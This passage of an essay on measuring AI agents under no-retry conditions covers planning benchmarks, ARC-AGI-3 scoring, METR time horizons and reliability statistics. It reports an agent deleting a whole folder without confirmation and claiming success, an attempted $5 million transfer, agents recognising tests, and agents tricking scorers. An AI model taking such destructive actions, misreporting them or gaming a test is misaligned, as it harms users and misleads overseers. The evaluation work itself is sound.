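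Illegal actions ended about two-thirds of the online attempts at solvable tasks. The agents could have avoided many of these actions by checking the current state first, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised checking when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted at all, it never checked. The lack of checking doesn't explain why the online agents did worse than the offline planners, which couldn't check either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the online agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan.

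If that's right, a low score in a test without retries may partly reflect how the harness elicits actions, and the same model might do better if it had to finish a plan before acting. Neither the added memory nor the added critic beat plain ReAct for any model, perhaps because the critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the state itself. Offline, the search over partial plans used 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered success for three of the four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 20 points, but no gain from prompting remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

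The paper recommends having a validator block illegal actions before they are executed. That seems sensible for deployment, but in an evaluation it would let the agent retry without penalty after each illegal action that would otherwise have ended the run, so a tester would have to report the validator as part of the retry allowance.

The 40% result can't be assumed to represent current agents, because reasoning models have changed offline scores so much. The study also doesn't establish whether those models still have a gap between planning and acting. Even the two best results are imprecise because there were only 40 solvable tasks. Their 95% intervals are 65% to 90% offline and 25% to 55% online.

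### When no plan exists

An agent whose mistakes are permanent also needs to recognise when it shouldn't start. In the same study, the models correctly declared a task unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks. Most of the offline successes came from one task, in which a robot has no free hand to pick anything up. Online, about nine in ten of the attempts that failed to recognise an unsolvable task ended with an illegal action. The models wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

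Newer models do better, at least with some kinds of impossible task. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) made solvable tasks impossible by removing information or tools, or by adding contradictory demands. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory demands and 75% of those missing a necessary tool, but only 40% of those missing necessary information. It went ahead with the rest as if it had what it needed.

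### Whole plans and next steps

*Agent Planning Benchmark* is mainly designed to separate planning a whole task from choosing what to do next. It has 4,209 cases from 22 fields, some with images or video. In *holistic* planning, the model receives a request and a set of tools and writes the complete sequence of tool calls. In *step-wise* planning, it receives a partly completed task, including the results of earlier calls, and predicts the next one, two or three actions. Sun and colleagues ran 12 models in both formats on the same 300 underlying tasks. The table also includes the results for predicting three actions.

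| Model | Whole plan | Next action | Next three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 86.3% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.3% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3% | 87.0% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 73.7% | 40.0% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 11.7% | 60.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of 12 models | 42.3% | 76.1% | 47.0% |

On average, the models were 34 points better at choosing the next action than at writing the whole plan. GPT-4o is only 14 points behind GPT-5 on the next action but 52 points behind on whole plans, so a test of single actions would hide most of the difference between them. Adding irrelevant tools also lowered scores more on whole plans. GPT-5's score dropped by 22 points on whole plans and by 7 on the next action.

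The gap doesn't measure retrying, because a whole plan contains more decisions and one wrong decision can spoil it. The step-wise format also takes the earlier steps from a trajectory the researchers had checked, so the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. An agent that picks the right next action 87% of the time when the earlier steps are correct could still fail when it has to choose those steps itself.

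The scores for three actions make the comparison harder. GPT-5 scored 67.3%, close to the 66.5% expected from three independent choices at 87.3% each ($0.873^3$), which suggests that each action adds its own chance of error. If so, GPT-5 should score lower on a complete plan than on three actions, but it scores higher. The two formats probably require different levels of detail, since the exact content of a later action often depends on results the model hasn't seen. These percentages also aren't comparable with those from PDDL tests, because another language model graded the plans instead of a formal validator.

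To find out whether better plans lead to better results, Sun and colleagues had three models carry out 400 tasks in two simulated environments, one of them a successor to τ-bench. In five of six comparisons, models scored higher when they wrote a plan first than when they acted directly, by 0.5 to 11 points out of 100. Revising the plan before acting added another 3 to 7 points in every case. The models revised their plans after a critique by Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model that was told not to leak hidden reference material. A model wouldn't have this help on a new job, so the gain from revision doesn't show what it could do alone.

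### Carrying out a plan that someone else wrote

A tester can also supply a good plan and measure only how well the agent carries it out. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) did this with 104 tasks on live websites. For instance, the human plan for finding deals at an amusement park is to go to the park's page and then open its ticket store. The agent has to turn each step into clicks and typing.

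Even with the human plan, the small model GPT-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and about a third of the links it tried to open directly didn't exist. In the amusement park example, where the agent followed its own plan, it tried three times to select the park from a menu and failed each time.

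Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution, rather than high-level planning, is the main bottleneck. That is true given how they divide the two, but the human plans averaged only three steps and left the agent to choose about seven actions. To decide which button leads to the ticket store, an agent has to predict what the button will do, so part of what they call execution is planning in the sense used here. The success rates are approximate because they were scored by a language model, which matched the researchers' judgments on 43 of 50 sampled outcomes.

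For websites, testing the plan alone would clearly make agents look better than they are. It may also be unfair, because an agent that has seen only the homepage can't know whether the site has a page for deals. Aghzal and colleagues let the agents revise their plans once, after a step had failed repeatedly. Success rose substantially, although the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was minimal. The revised plans were less like the human plans than the original ones were. In GPT-5-nano's ordinary-language plans, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

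This kind of replanning is a retry, but part of what the agent gained was information it could get only by acting. A plan can allow for missing facts by including alternatives. For the amusement park, GPT-5-nano's plan included looking under tickets or prices if the site had no deals section. An agent with only one attempt needs such fallbacks, but comparison with a human plan can count them as faults. In a task about a video game guide, the graders classed the step "If no suitable walkthrough is found, perform an alternate search" as matching nothing in the human plan, and the paper describes steps in this category as redundant or irrelevant.

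A formal validator would avoid this problem if its model of the world covered every branch, but nobody has such a model of a live website. A fair test on a live website has to let the agent inspect the site before it commits itself, which is possible in interactive tests that penalize mistakes.

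## Tests in which an agent must act and cannot take mistakes back

In an interactive test, the agent sees the result of each action, so it can learn things that no plan written in advance could include. The tester then needs another way to penalize mistakes. Some tests contain dead ends, some count every action against the agent, and others let the agent look around freely but act only once.

### Dead ends, charges and single commits

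In a test with dead ends, a wrong move can make the goal unreachable, and the agent can't undo it or start again. Sokoban and τ-bench both contain such moves. Wrong moves that the agent can reverse carry no penalty. An agent may continue long after the goal becomes unreachable, so the tester should record the step at which that happened as well as the step at which the attempt ended. If the tester can save states, Shaik and Venkataraman's brute-force search for a recovery can find the step at which the goal became unreachable.

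If every action carries a penalty, mistakes that the agent can undo also lower its score. Robot navigation tests use a similar measure, which gives less credit for a success the longer the robot's path.

In a single-commit test, the agent may inspect as much as it likes but can take only one action that changes anything. A booking agent, for example, could search a read-only copy of the airline's database and then make one booking. The search agents that Zhai and colleagues tested worked in much the same way: they could search several times but answered once. This design comes closest to measuring one-shot competence, but it suits only tasks in which inspecting and acting are separate.

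Suppose the sign in the 20-door corridor hangs four steps from the entrance. An agent that walks there, reads it and opens the right door uses five actions. If agents can open only one door, this agent scores 100% and the guesser averages 5%. If they can open any number of doors but the score is (5 / number of actions)², capped at 100%, a guesser that never tries the same door twice averages 42%. Lowering the score for extra actions therefore penalises guessing much less than making mistakes irreversible does, unless the task has so many possible moves that guessing takes very long.

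### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a prominent test of 135 puzzle games in which actions count against the score. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. On each turn the player presses one of five keys, clicks on a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move.

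Only actions in the game count, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent can therefore compare any number of plans before it moves, or try them out in a program it has written to imitate the game.

The standard of comparison comes from members of the public, about ten per game, who had never seen the game before. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and takes the upper median, which is third place out of four or five. If that person needed $h$ actions and the agent needed $a$, the agent's score for the level is

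$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the example of a level with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent that uses 10 scores 100%, one that uses 20 scores 25%, and one that uses 100 scores 1%. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.) A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. An agent that completes only four of five levels can't score more than 10/15, or 67%.

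Restarting a level also counts as an action. An agent can restart the current level at any time but can't return to a completed one (*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, 2026). Once the game is over, a restart is the only valid move (ARC Prize, *Actions*). The wasted moves usually lower the score more than the restart itself, because the action count is cumulative (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). For example, if the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that loses after 15, restarts and then wins in 12 has used 28, including the restart, so it scores $(20/28)^2$, or 51%.

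ARC-AGI-3 therefore penalizes retries but doesn't forbid them. The foundation argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, since an agent that takes fewer actions is less exposed to hazards. That is reasonable in a game where the worst outcome is a restart. But an agent working with a company's records can delete a database in a single action, and an action count wouldn't measure the damage.

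The foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at that point would earn only 4%. But the agent loses its chance at the later levels, which carry more weight, so the effect could be larger for an agent that is slow to learn a game and then plays it well.

### Why exploration still pays

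The score counts an exploratory move the same as a mistake, but an agent loses nothing by exploring as much as the people who set the baseline, who also had to find out the rules. More exploration raises the score whenever it saves more actions than it uses. Because each level has its own score, exploration can also raise the score when the total number of actions stays the same. In this invented example, the baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels.

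| Agent | Actions on level 1 | Actions on each later level | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries through level 1 | 20 | 25 | 120 | 66% |
| Explores on level 1 | 40 | 20 | 120 | 95% |

The agent that explores gives up three quarters of its credit on level 1, which accounts for only a fifteenth of the game's score.

However, winning a level doesn't prove that an agent has learned the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists three common failures, one of which is that a model beats a level but can't use that success to choose the right actions afterwards. Luck is meant to play a small part, and the foundation's standard is that random play should win a level at most once in 10,000 tries. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 tries. Informed trial and error did better in a 2025 preview competition,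 where the winning program explored as many actions as it could to find a solution and scored 12.58%.

### Scores from March to September 2026

The table gives results on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, and the figure for Opus 5 comes from *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder.

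| Model | Official set-up, now the Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the March launch) | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none".

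The descriptions of the adapter mention no extra actions, free restarts or hints from the scorer. The 36-point gap most likely arose because the model could better remember what it had already seen, and so had less to rediscover. The forgetful guesser also has to rediscover what it has already seen. The Standard figures, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are the better ones for comparing models. The adapter figure is more relevant for predicting how Astra will do in a product that preserves its reasoning.

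OpenAI had raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% for Sol with those settings. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI reported a tripling, so the two scores probably don't come from the same games. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that general settings available to all users are acceptable if testers report them and their cost. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark.

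An agent can score near 100% without getting everything right the first time. If the baseline is 45 actions, an agent can lose after 20, restart, win in another 20 and still beat the baseline. Astra probably didn't do this often. R&D World reports that in the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra averaged 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. That count would include any moves before a restart. Reporting the number of lost attempts per level would show how often Astra had to restart.

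The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). So a person picked at random would often fail, though some players may have given up on a hard game. The forum commenter momom2 objects that the metric guarantees high human scores and is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. The scores of 7.8%, 30.2% and 62.7% suggest that it is more graded than that, but the human figure depends on the method because the baseline describes only people who completed a level.

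### Deletions and payments

When an agent has access to accounts and files, testers need to count its harmful actions separately from its successes. UndoBench does this for duplicated effects, such as a second payment. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one case, the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash did not ask for confirmation. It deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, and reported success.

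In another case, an agent tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the account didn't hold enough money. A scorer that checked the final balance would have found no damage. The paper calls this accidental safety, and testers should count such attempts as harmful actions even when the simulation blocks them.

A test should also catch agents that are too cautious. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) gives an agent three kinds of account. The first has unusual login activity, which may or may not justify action. The second is under a legal hold, so the agent must preserve it. The third belongs to a confirmed botnet, and policy requires the agent to remove it. An agent that never deletes anything would preserve the account under legal hold but fail to remove the botnet account.

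In the paper's multi-step test, a baseline model with 8 billion parameters began 3.2% of its episodes with a destructive action and ended 6.4% with one. For a baseline model with 3 billion parameters, the rates were 12.4% and 25.0%. At least half of the destructive endings therefore came after a first action that wasn't destructive, and a test of first actions alone would have missed them. Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents.

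### The same tasks under five conditions

A tester can measure how much an agent relies on retries by running it on the same tasks under five conditions, with the same total number of tokens in each.

- **Blind plan:** The agent receives the starting information and writes a complete plan. The harness carries it out without showing the agent any results.
- **Observation without undo:** The agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, but it can't restore an earlier state.
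- **Observation with undo:** The agent can also return to any earlier state.
- **Independent attempts:** The agent makes five attempts without undo, each from a fresh start, with a fifth of the tokens and no record of the others. The task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.
- **Attempts with memory:** The agent makes the same five attempts but can read the record of its earlier failures.

The figures below are invented, for a test with 200 tasks.

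| Condition | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blind plan | 44 | 22% |
| Observation without undo | 82 | 41% |
| Observation with undo | 126 | 63% |
| Five independent attempts | 116 | 58% |
| Five attempts with memory | 138 | 69% |

For work that doesn't allow a second try, the relevant figure is 41%. Observation accounts for 19 of those points. Some come from facts the agent learned along the way, and some from repairs by ordinary means, such as walking back to a junction. The tester can estimate how much the facts contributed by letting the agent inspect everything with read-only commands before it writes its blind plan. If that raised the blind score from 22% to 30%, 8 of the 19 points would come from facts the agent could have looked up in advance.

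This agent's success rate is 22 points higher when it can undo its mistakes. Making five independent attempts instead of a single long one adds a net 17 points. If a single attempt with a fifth of the tokens succeeds 34% of the time, then shortening the attempt lowers the success rate by 7 points and the four extra attempts raise it by 24. Letting the agent remember its earlier attempts adds another 11 points, some of which may come simply from knowing that those attempts failed.

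The tester should compare the conditions task by task. If the agent solved 50 tasks only with undo and 6 only without it, the 95% interval for the 22-point gain would run from about 15 to 29 points. The agent also has to know which condition applies. If the blind plan scores higher than acting with observation, as offline planning did in the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the tester should examine the harness more closely.

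### What no agent could have known

Even a perfect planner often fails on the first try in a task like the corridor without a sign. For a task with one irreversible choice, the highest possible success rate is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_{a}\,P(\text{success}\mid a,o)\right],$$

where $o$ is everything the agent could safely find out beforehand and $a$ is the choice it makes. The best agent picks the choice most likely to succeed given what it could know, and $C$ averages that chance over the possible situations.

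Suppose the 200 tasks were corridors with 20 doors each. In 120 of them a sign identifies the right door, in 40 it narrows the choice to four, and in 40 there is no sign. The best possible agent would escape all 120 corridors in the first group and, on average, 10 in the second and 2 in the third, for a ceiling of 132 out of 200, or 66%. An agent that scores 41% is 25 points below the ceiling, and better planning could not recover the other 34 points it missed.

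Undo raises this ceiling to 100%, because an agent can learn from a wrong guess and then reverse it. Some of the 22 points that undo added may therefore come from reversing unlucky guesses that no planner could have avoided.

ARC Prize ran into the same problem. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could prevent a player from finishing in the fewest possible actions, however well they continued. The foundation originally scored players against the second-best human, who might have been lucky, so one unlucky choice could largely determine a player's score. It switched to the median human, which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it.

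Testers can rarely calculate the ceiling exactly for real tasks. The task's author can list each fact the agent needs and where the agent could have found it. The tester can also reveal a hidden fact at the start and see how much the score rises, though the agent might have discovered that fact by itself. First-time human players provide a lower bound. If 60% of them succeed with the same information, the ceiling is at least 60%.

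### How many clean runs a claim of reliability needs

An agent that makes payments may need a success rate of 99% or more, and showing this takes many runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. To claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence after a clean record, a tester needs an $n$ large enough that an agent at exactly 99% would produce such a record at most 5% of the time:

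$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

The tester therefore needs 299 successes without a failure.

| Reliability claimed, at 95% confidence | Successes needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The 99% claim requires 473 runs if the tester plans in advance to allow one failure, and 628 if the plan allows two. A good agent can easily fail the 299-run test, since one with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 runs without a failure.

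Most agent tests are much too small to establish a very high success rate. If an agent played all 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games without losing an attempt, the result would support a claim that it succeeds at least about 95% of the time. Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve the problem. If an agent either always or never succeeds on a given task, ten successful runs on each of 30 tasks provide no more evidence about new tasks than one run on each, which is enough to claim a success rate of at least about 90%. The agent's high pass^k is good evidence only about the tasks in the test.

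The scorer has to be even more reliable than the agent. If it wrongly marks one success in a thousand as a failure, a perfect agent has a 26% chance of at least one recorded failure in 299 runs.

Testers can also introduce retries of their own. Suppose a developer changes the agent after each failure and starts counting again, but the changes leave the true success rate at 99%. The agent then has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean record in ten rounds. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who call rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves "benchmaxxing". A report should therefore include every round, or use only a final round on new tasks.

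### Leaked tasks, recognised tests and refusals

An attempt counts as a first try only if the agent hasn't seen the task before. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human solutions, to show why it keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes a less obvious case. An agent running on GPT-5.6 scored 100 on the public games and wrote manuals, and the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using those manuals. The second agent benefited from what the first had already found out, though its runs may look like excellent first tries.

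Training on similar tasks is harder to detect than a leaked solution. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have trained the model for such puzzles without using the exact games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says this fits training on puzzles of that genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

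An agent may also recognise that it is in a test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC benchmark, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. If an agent infers that files or money aren't real, it may take risks that it would avoid in real use, or it may be unusually careful because it expects a check. A tester can look for either effect by running two versions of a task that differ only in how realistic they appear and comparing the rates of harmful actions.

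An agent can avoid every mistake by refusing to act, so testers should report successes, harmful failures and refusals separately. Suppose two agents are each given 100 tasks. The bold one acts on all of them, succeeding 80 times and causing harm 20 times. The careful one succeeds 68 times, causes harm twice, and refuses the other 30 tasks, referring them to a person. The bold agent has the higher success rate, but if each success gains €1, each harmful failure costs €9 and a referral costs nothing, it loses €100 while the careful agent gains €50.

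More generally, if a success is worth $b$ and a failure costs $c$, an agent should act only when its chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{c}{b+c},$$

which is 90% in this example. An agent can apply this rule only if it can estimate its own chances reasonably well. Refusals have a cost in practice, since someone has to do the work, and a tester who knows that cost can add it to the comparison. ARC-AGI-3 can't reward this kind of judgement, because an agent that stops playing scores zero on every level it hasn't completed.

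## How task time horizons are measured and what retries they allow

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures for how long a task an agent can complete. In March 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR calculates these figures from success rates, so they do not measure how long an agent can work without supervision, and most of the underlying tasks let an agent correct its mistakes.

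### From working times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests stock trades on past data, with a target of 30 times its original speed.

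The method has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task while someone times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If there are no usable times, a researcher estimates the length.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. Where the program gives a graded score, a run succeeds if it reaches a threshold that represents human performance.
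3. METR fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length.
4. The agent's time horizon is the length at which its curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$p=\sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h-\log t)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $p$ is the predicted success rate, $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $t=h$, the two logarithms cancel and $p$ is one half. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to $p=1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$. An invented agent with a horizon of one hour and $\beta=1$ would therefore complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

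METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make an agent's actual results most likely. It divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

The calculation does not use the time the agent spent working. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, and that agents are usually much faster than people. He also warns against delegating every task shorter than the horizon. The invented agent, for example, still fails one in five tasks that take people a quarter as long as its horizon.

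The figure also depends on whose time METR measures. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A horizon of five contractor hours could therefore correspond to 17 minutes to an hour of a maintainer's work. Horizons can differ even more between kinds of work. The later note reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

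### What counts as a try

METR averages the results across runs instead of counting a task as solved if any run succeeds. Kwa and colleagues say the number of runs varies slightly because a few failed due to problems with METR's infrastructure.

Averaging over runs can make a large difference to the horizon. Suppose METR had counted a task as solved if any of eight runs succeeded, and that the invented agent's chance of success depended only on task length. A task would then need a success rate of just 8.3% per run to have an even chance of counting as solved, since $1-(1-0.083)^8\approx 0.5$. The agent has that success rate on tasks of about 11 hours, so its horizon would rise from 1 hour to about 11. The horizon of an agent like agent B, which solves a given task either always or never, wouldn't change. The published horizons don't include this gain from retries for any agent.

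Within a run, the agents had no time limit and a generous token budget. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the set-up that people and agents share as a set of instructions, a field for the answer and a scorer. An agent can test and repair its work before it answers, so the horizon, like any pass@1 measure, permits iteration within a run. Best-of-n sampling of actions within a run might also lengthen the horizon, even though METR averages results across runs.

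The human times include corrections too. If an engineer spends 20 minutes finding her own bug, those 20 minutes count toward the task's length. But METR treats failed attempts by people and agents differently. In the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, which make up nearly all of the suite's tasks longer than one minute, only 286 of the 558 human attempts succeeded. The failures don't affect the task lengths, whereas an agent's failed runs lower its horizon. The METR note defends this choice on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Even so, a 50% success rate is closer to human performance on a single attempt than it sounds.

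### Mistakes that an agent can repair

The paper lists several systematic differences between its tasks and real work. One, as quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, is that the tasks are "unpunishing", because very few of them penalize mistakes. The paper also lists automatic scoring, the absence of other agents and the lack of tight resource limits.

Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong for the many programming jobs in which people also run their code and fix what breaks. His objection is much stronger for work in which a mistake can't be undone, since an agent could have a long horizon on METR's tasks without having to get any step right the first time.

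To check whether messier tasks are harder for agents, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, the agents did worse on the messier ones, but their success rates rose at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks.

A score that adds up 16 factors can't isolate the effect of irreversible mistakes. An agent might do worse because the instructions are vague, or because a bad early choice limits what it can do later. To separate the two, a tester would need pairs of tasks that differ only in whether the agent can recover from a mistake, like the robot table with and without a shelf below its edge.

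The paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and better tool use. Part of the evidence is a sample of failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by OpenAI's o1.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Gave up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
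| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed, and o1 rarely did. o1 had slightly more failures from poor planning, but this doesn't mean it planned worse, because it solved more of the tasks and so its failures came from harder ones. With about 30 runs per model, the table supports the difference in repeated actions but is weak evidence for the smaller differences.

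Better recovery alone can lengthen a horizon. In the earlier model of errors and repairs, an agent that makes an error on 5% of its steps and repairs 80% of its errors has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, that number rises to 138. Its horizon would double if longer tasks need proportionally more steps, even though it still makes errors on 5% of its steps. A longer horizon alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

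Some of the newer results depend heavily on tasks that suit trial and error. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the removed tasks included RE-Bench tasks on which the model had scored high. Its success rates on four RE-Bench tasks were 100%, 100%, 100% and 86%, compared with 0%, 25%, 50% and 25% for Claude Opus 4.5.

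A few tasks that ask the agent to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, account for much of the 12-hour figure. In these tasks, an agent can often measure the result of each change, keep what helps and discard the rest. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. The scores are good evidence about work where an agent can measure its progress.

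### Successes that exploit the scorer

An agent may also pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, for instance by finding the stored answers. METR's curve requires each run to be scored as a success or a failure, so the tester has to decide how to treat these passes.

Suppose an agent has an honest horizon of four hours with $\beta=1$. It tricks the scorer into accepting its work in a quarter of the runs that it would otherwise fail. The table shows the task length at which its success rate would cross 50% under three rules.

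| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 hours |
| Leave them out | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Count them as successes | 8 hours |

The agent's behaviour is identical in all three rows. Counting the runs as failures correctly measures how often the agent did the job, but may understate what it could do if it stopped looking for shortcuts. Leaving them out still raises the horizon, because it removes only runs that would otherwise count as failures. A tester who is unsure whether a run was honest should publish more than one estimate.

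Cheating would affect the estimate most on the suite's longest tasks, because there are few of them and agents succeed honestly on them less often. A few disputed runs could move the estimate by hours.

### Doubling times and the shortage of long tasks

Horizons have grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table compares the trends estimated from this suite with those in the original paper.

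| Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 2019–2025 | 207 days |
| Original suite | 2024 models | 143 days |
| SWE-bench Verified | Late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2019 | About 196 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days |

A doubling time of 207 days multiplies the horizon by 3.4 in a year, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. The SWE-bench doubling time is probably too short. Its task lengths are estimates for engineers who already know the code, and they seem to understate how long the easiest tasks take METR's contractors. That makes the weaker models' horizons too short, so growth since those models looks too fast.

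The horizon of an individual model is much less certain than the long-run trend. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Lee explains that to put an upper limit on an agent's ability, METR needs tasks that the agent can't solve, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

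Critics have focused on the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* says the test covers only 14 samples and links to a critique by Shashwat Goel. That number can't refer to the whole suite, which had 170 tasks at the time, but METR accepts that it has too few long tasks. The note by one of the paper's main authors says the lack of tasks longer than two hours is becoming a problem for evaluating future models.

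Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That narrowed the intervals for recent models, but only five of the 31 tasks have measured human times. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less and that it had to build new ones. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could measure, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with those tasks.

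### How far other analyses move the estimate

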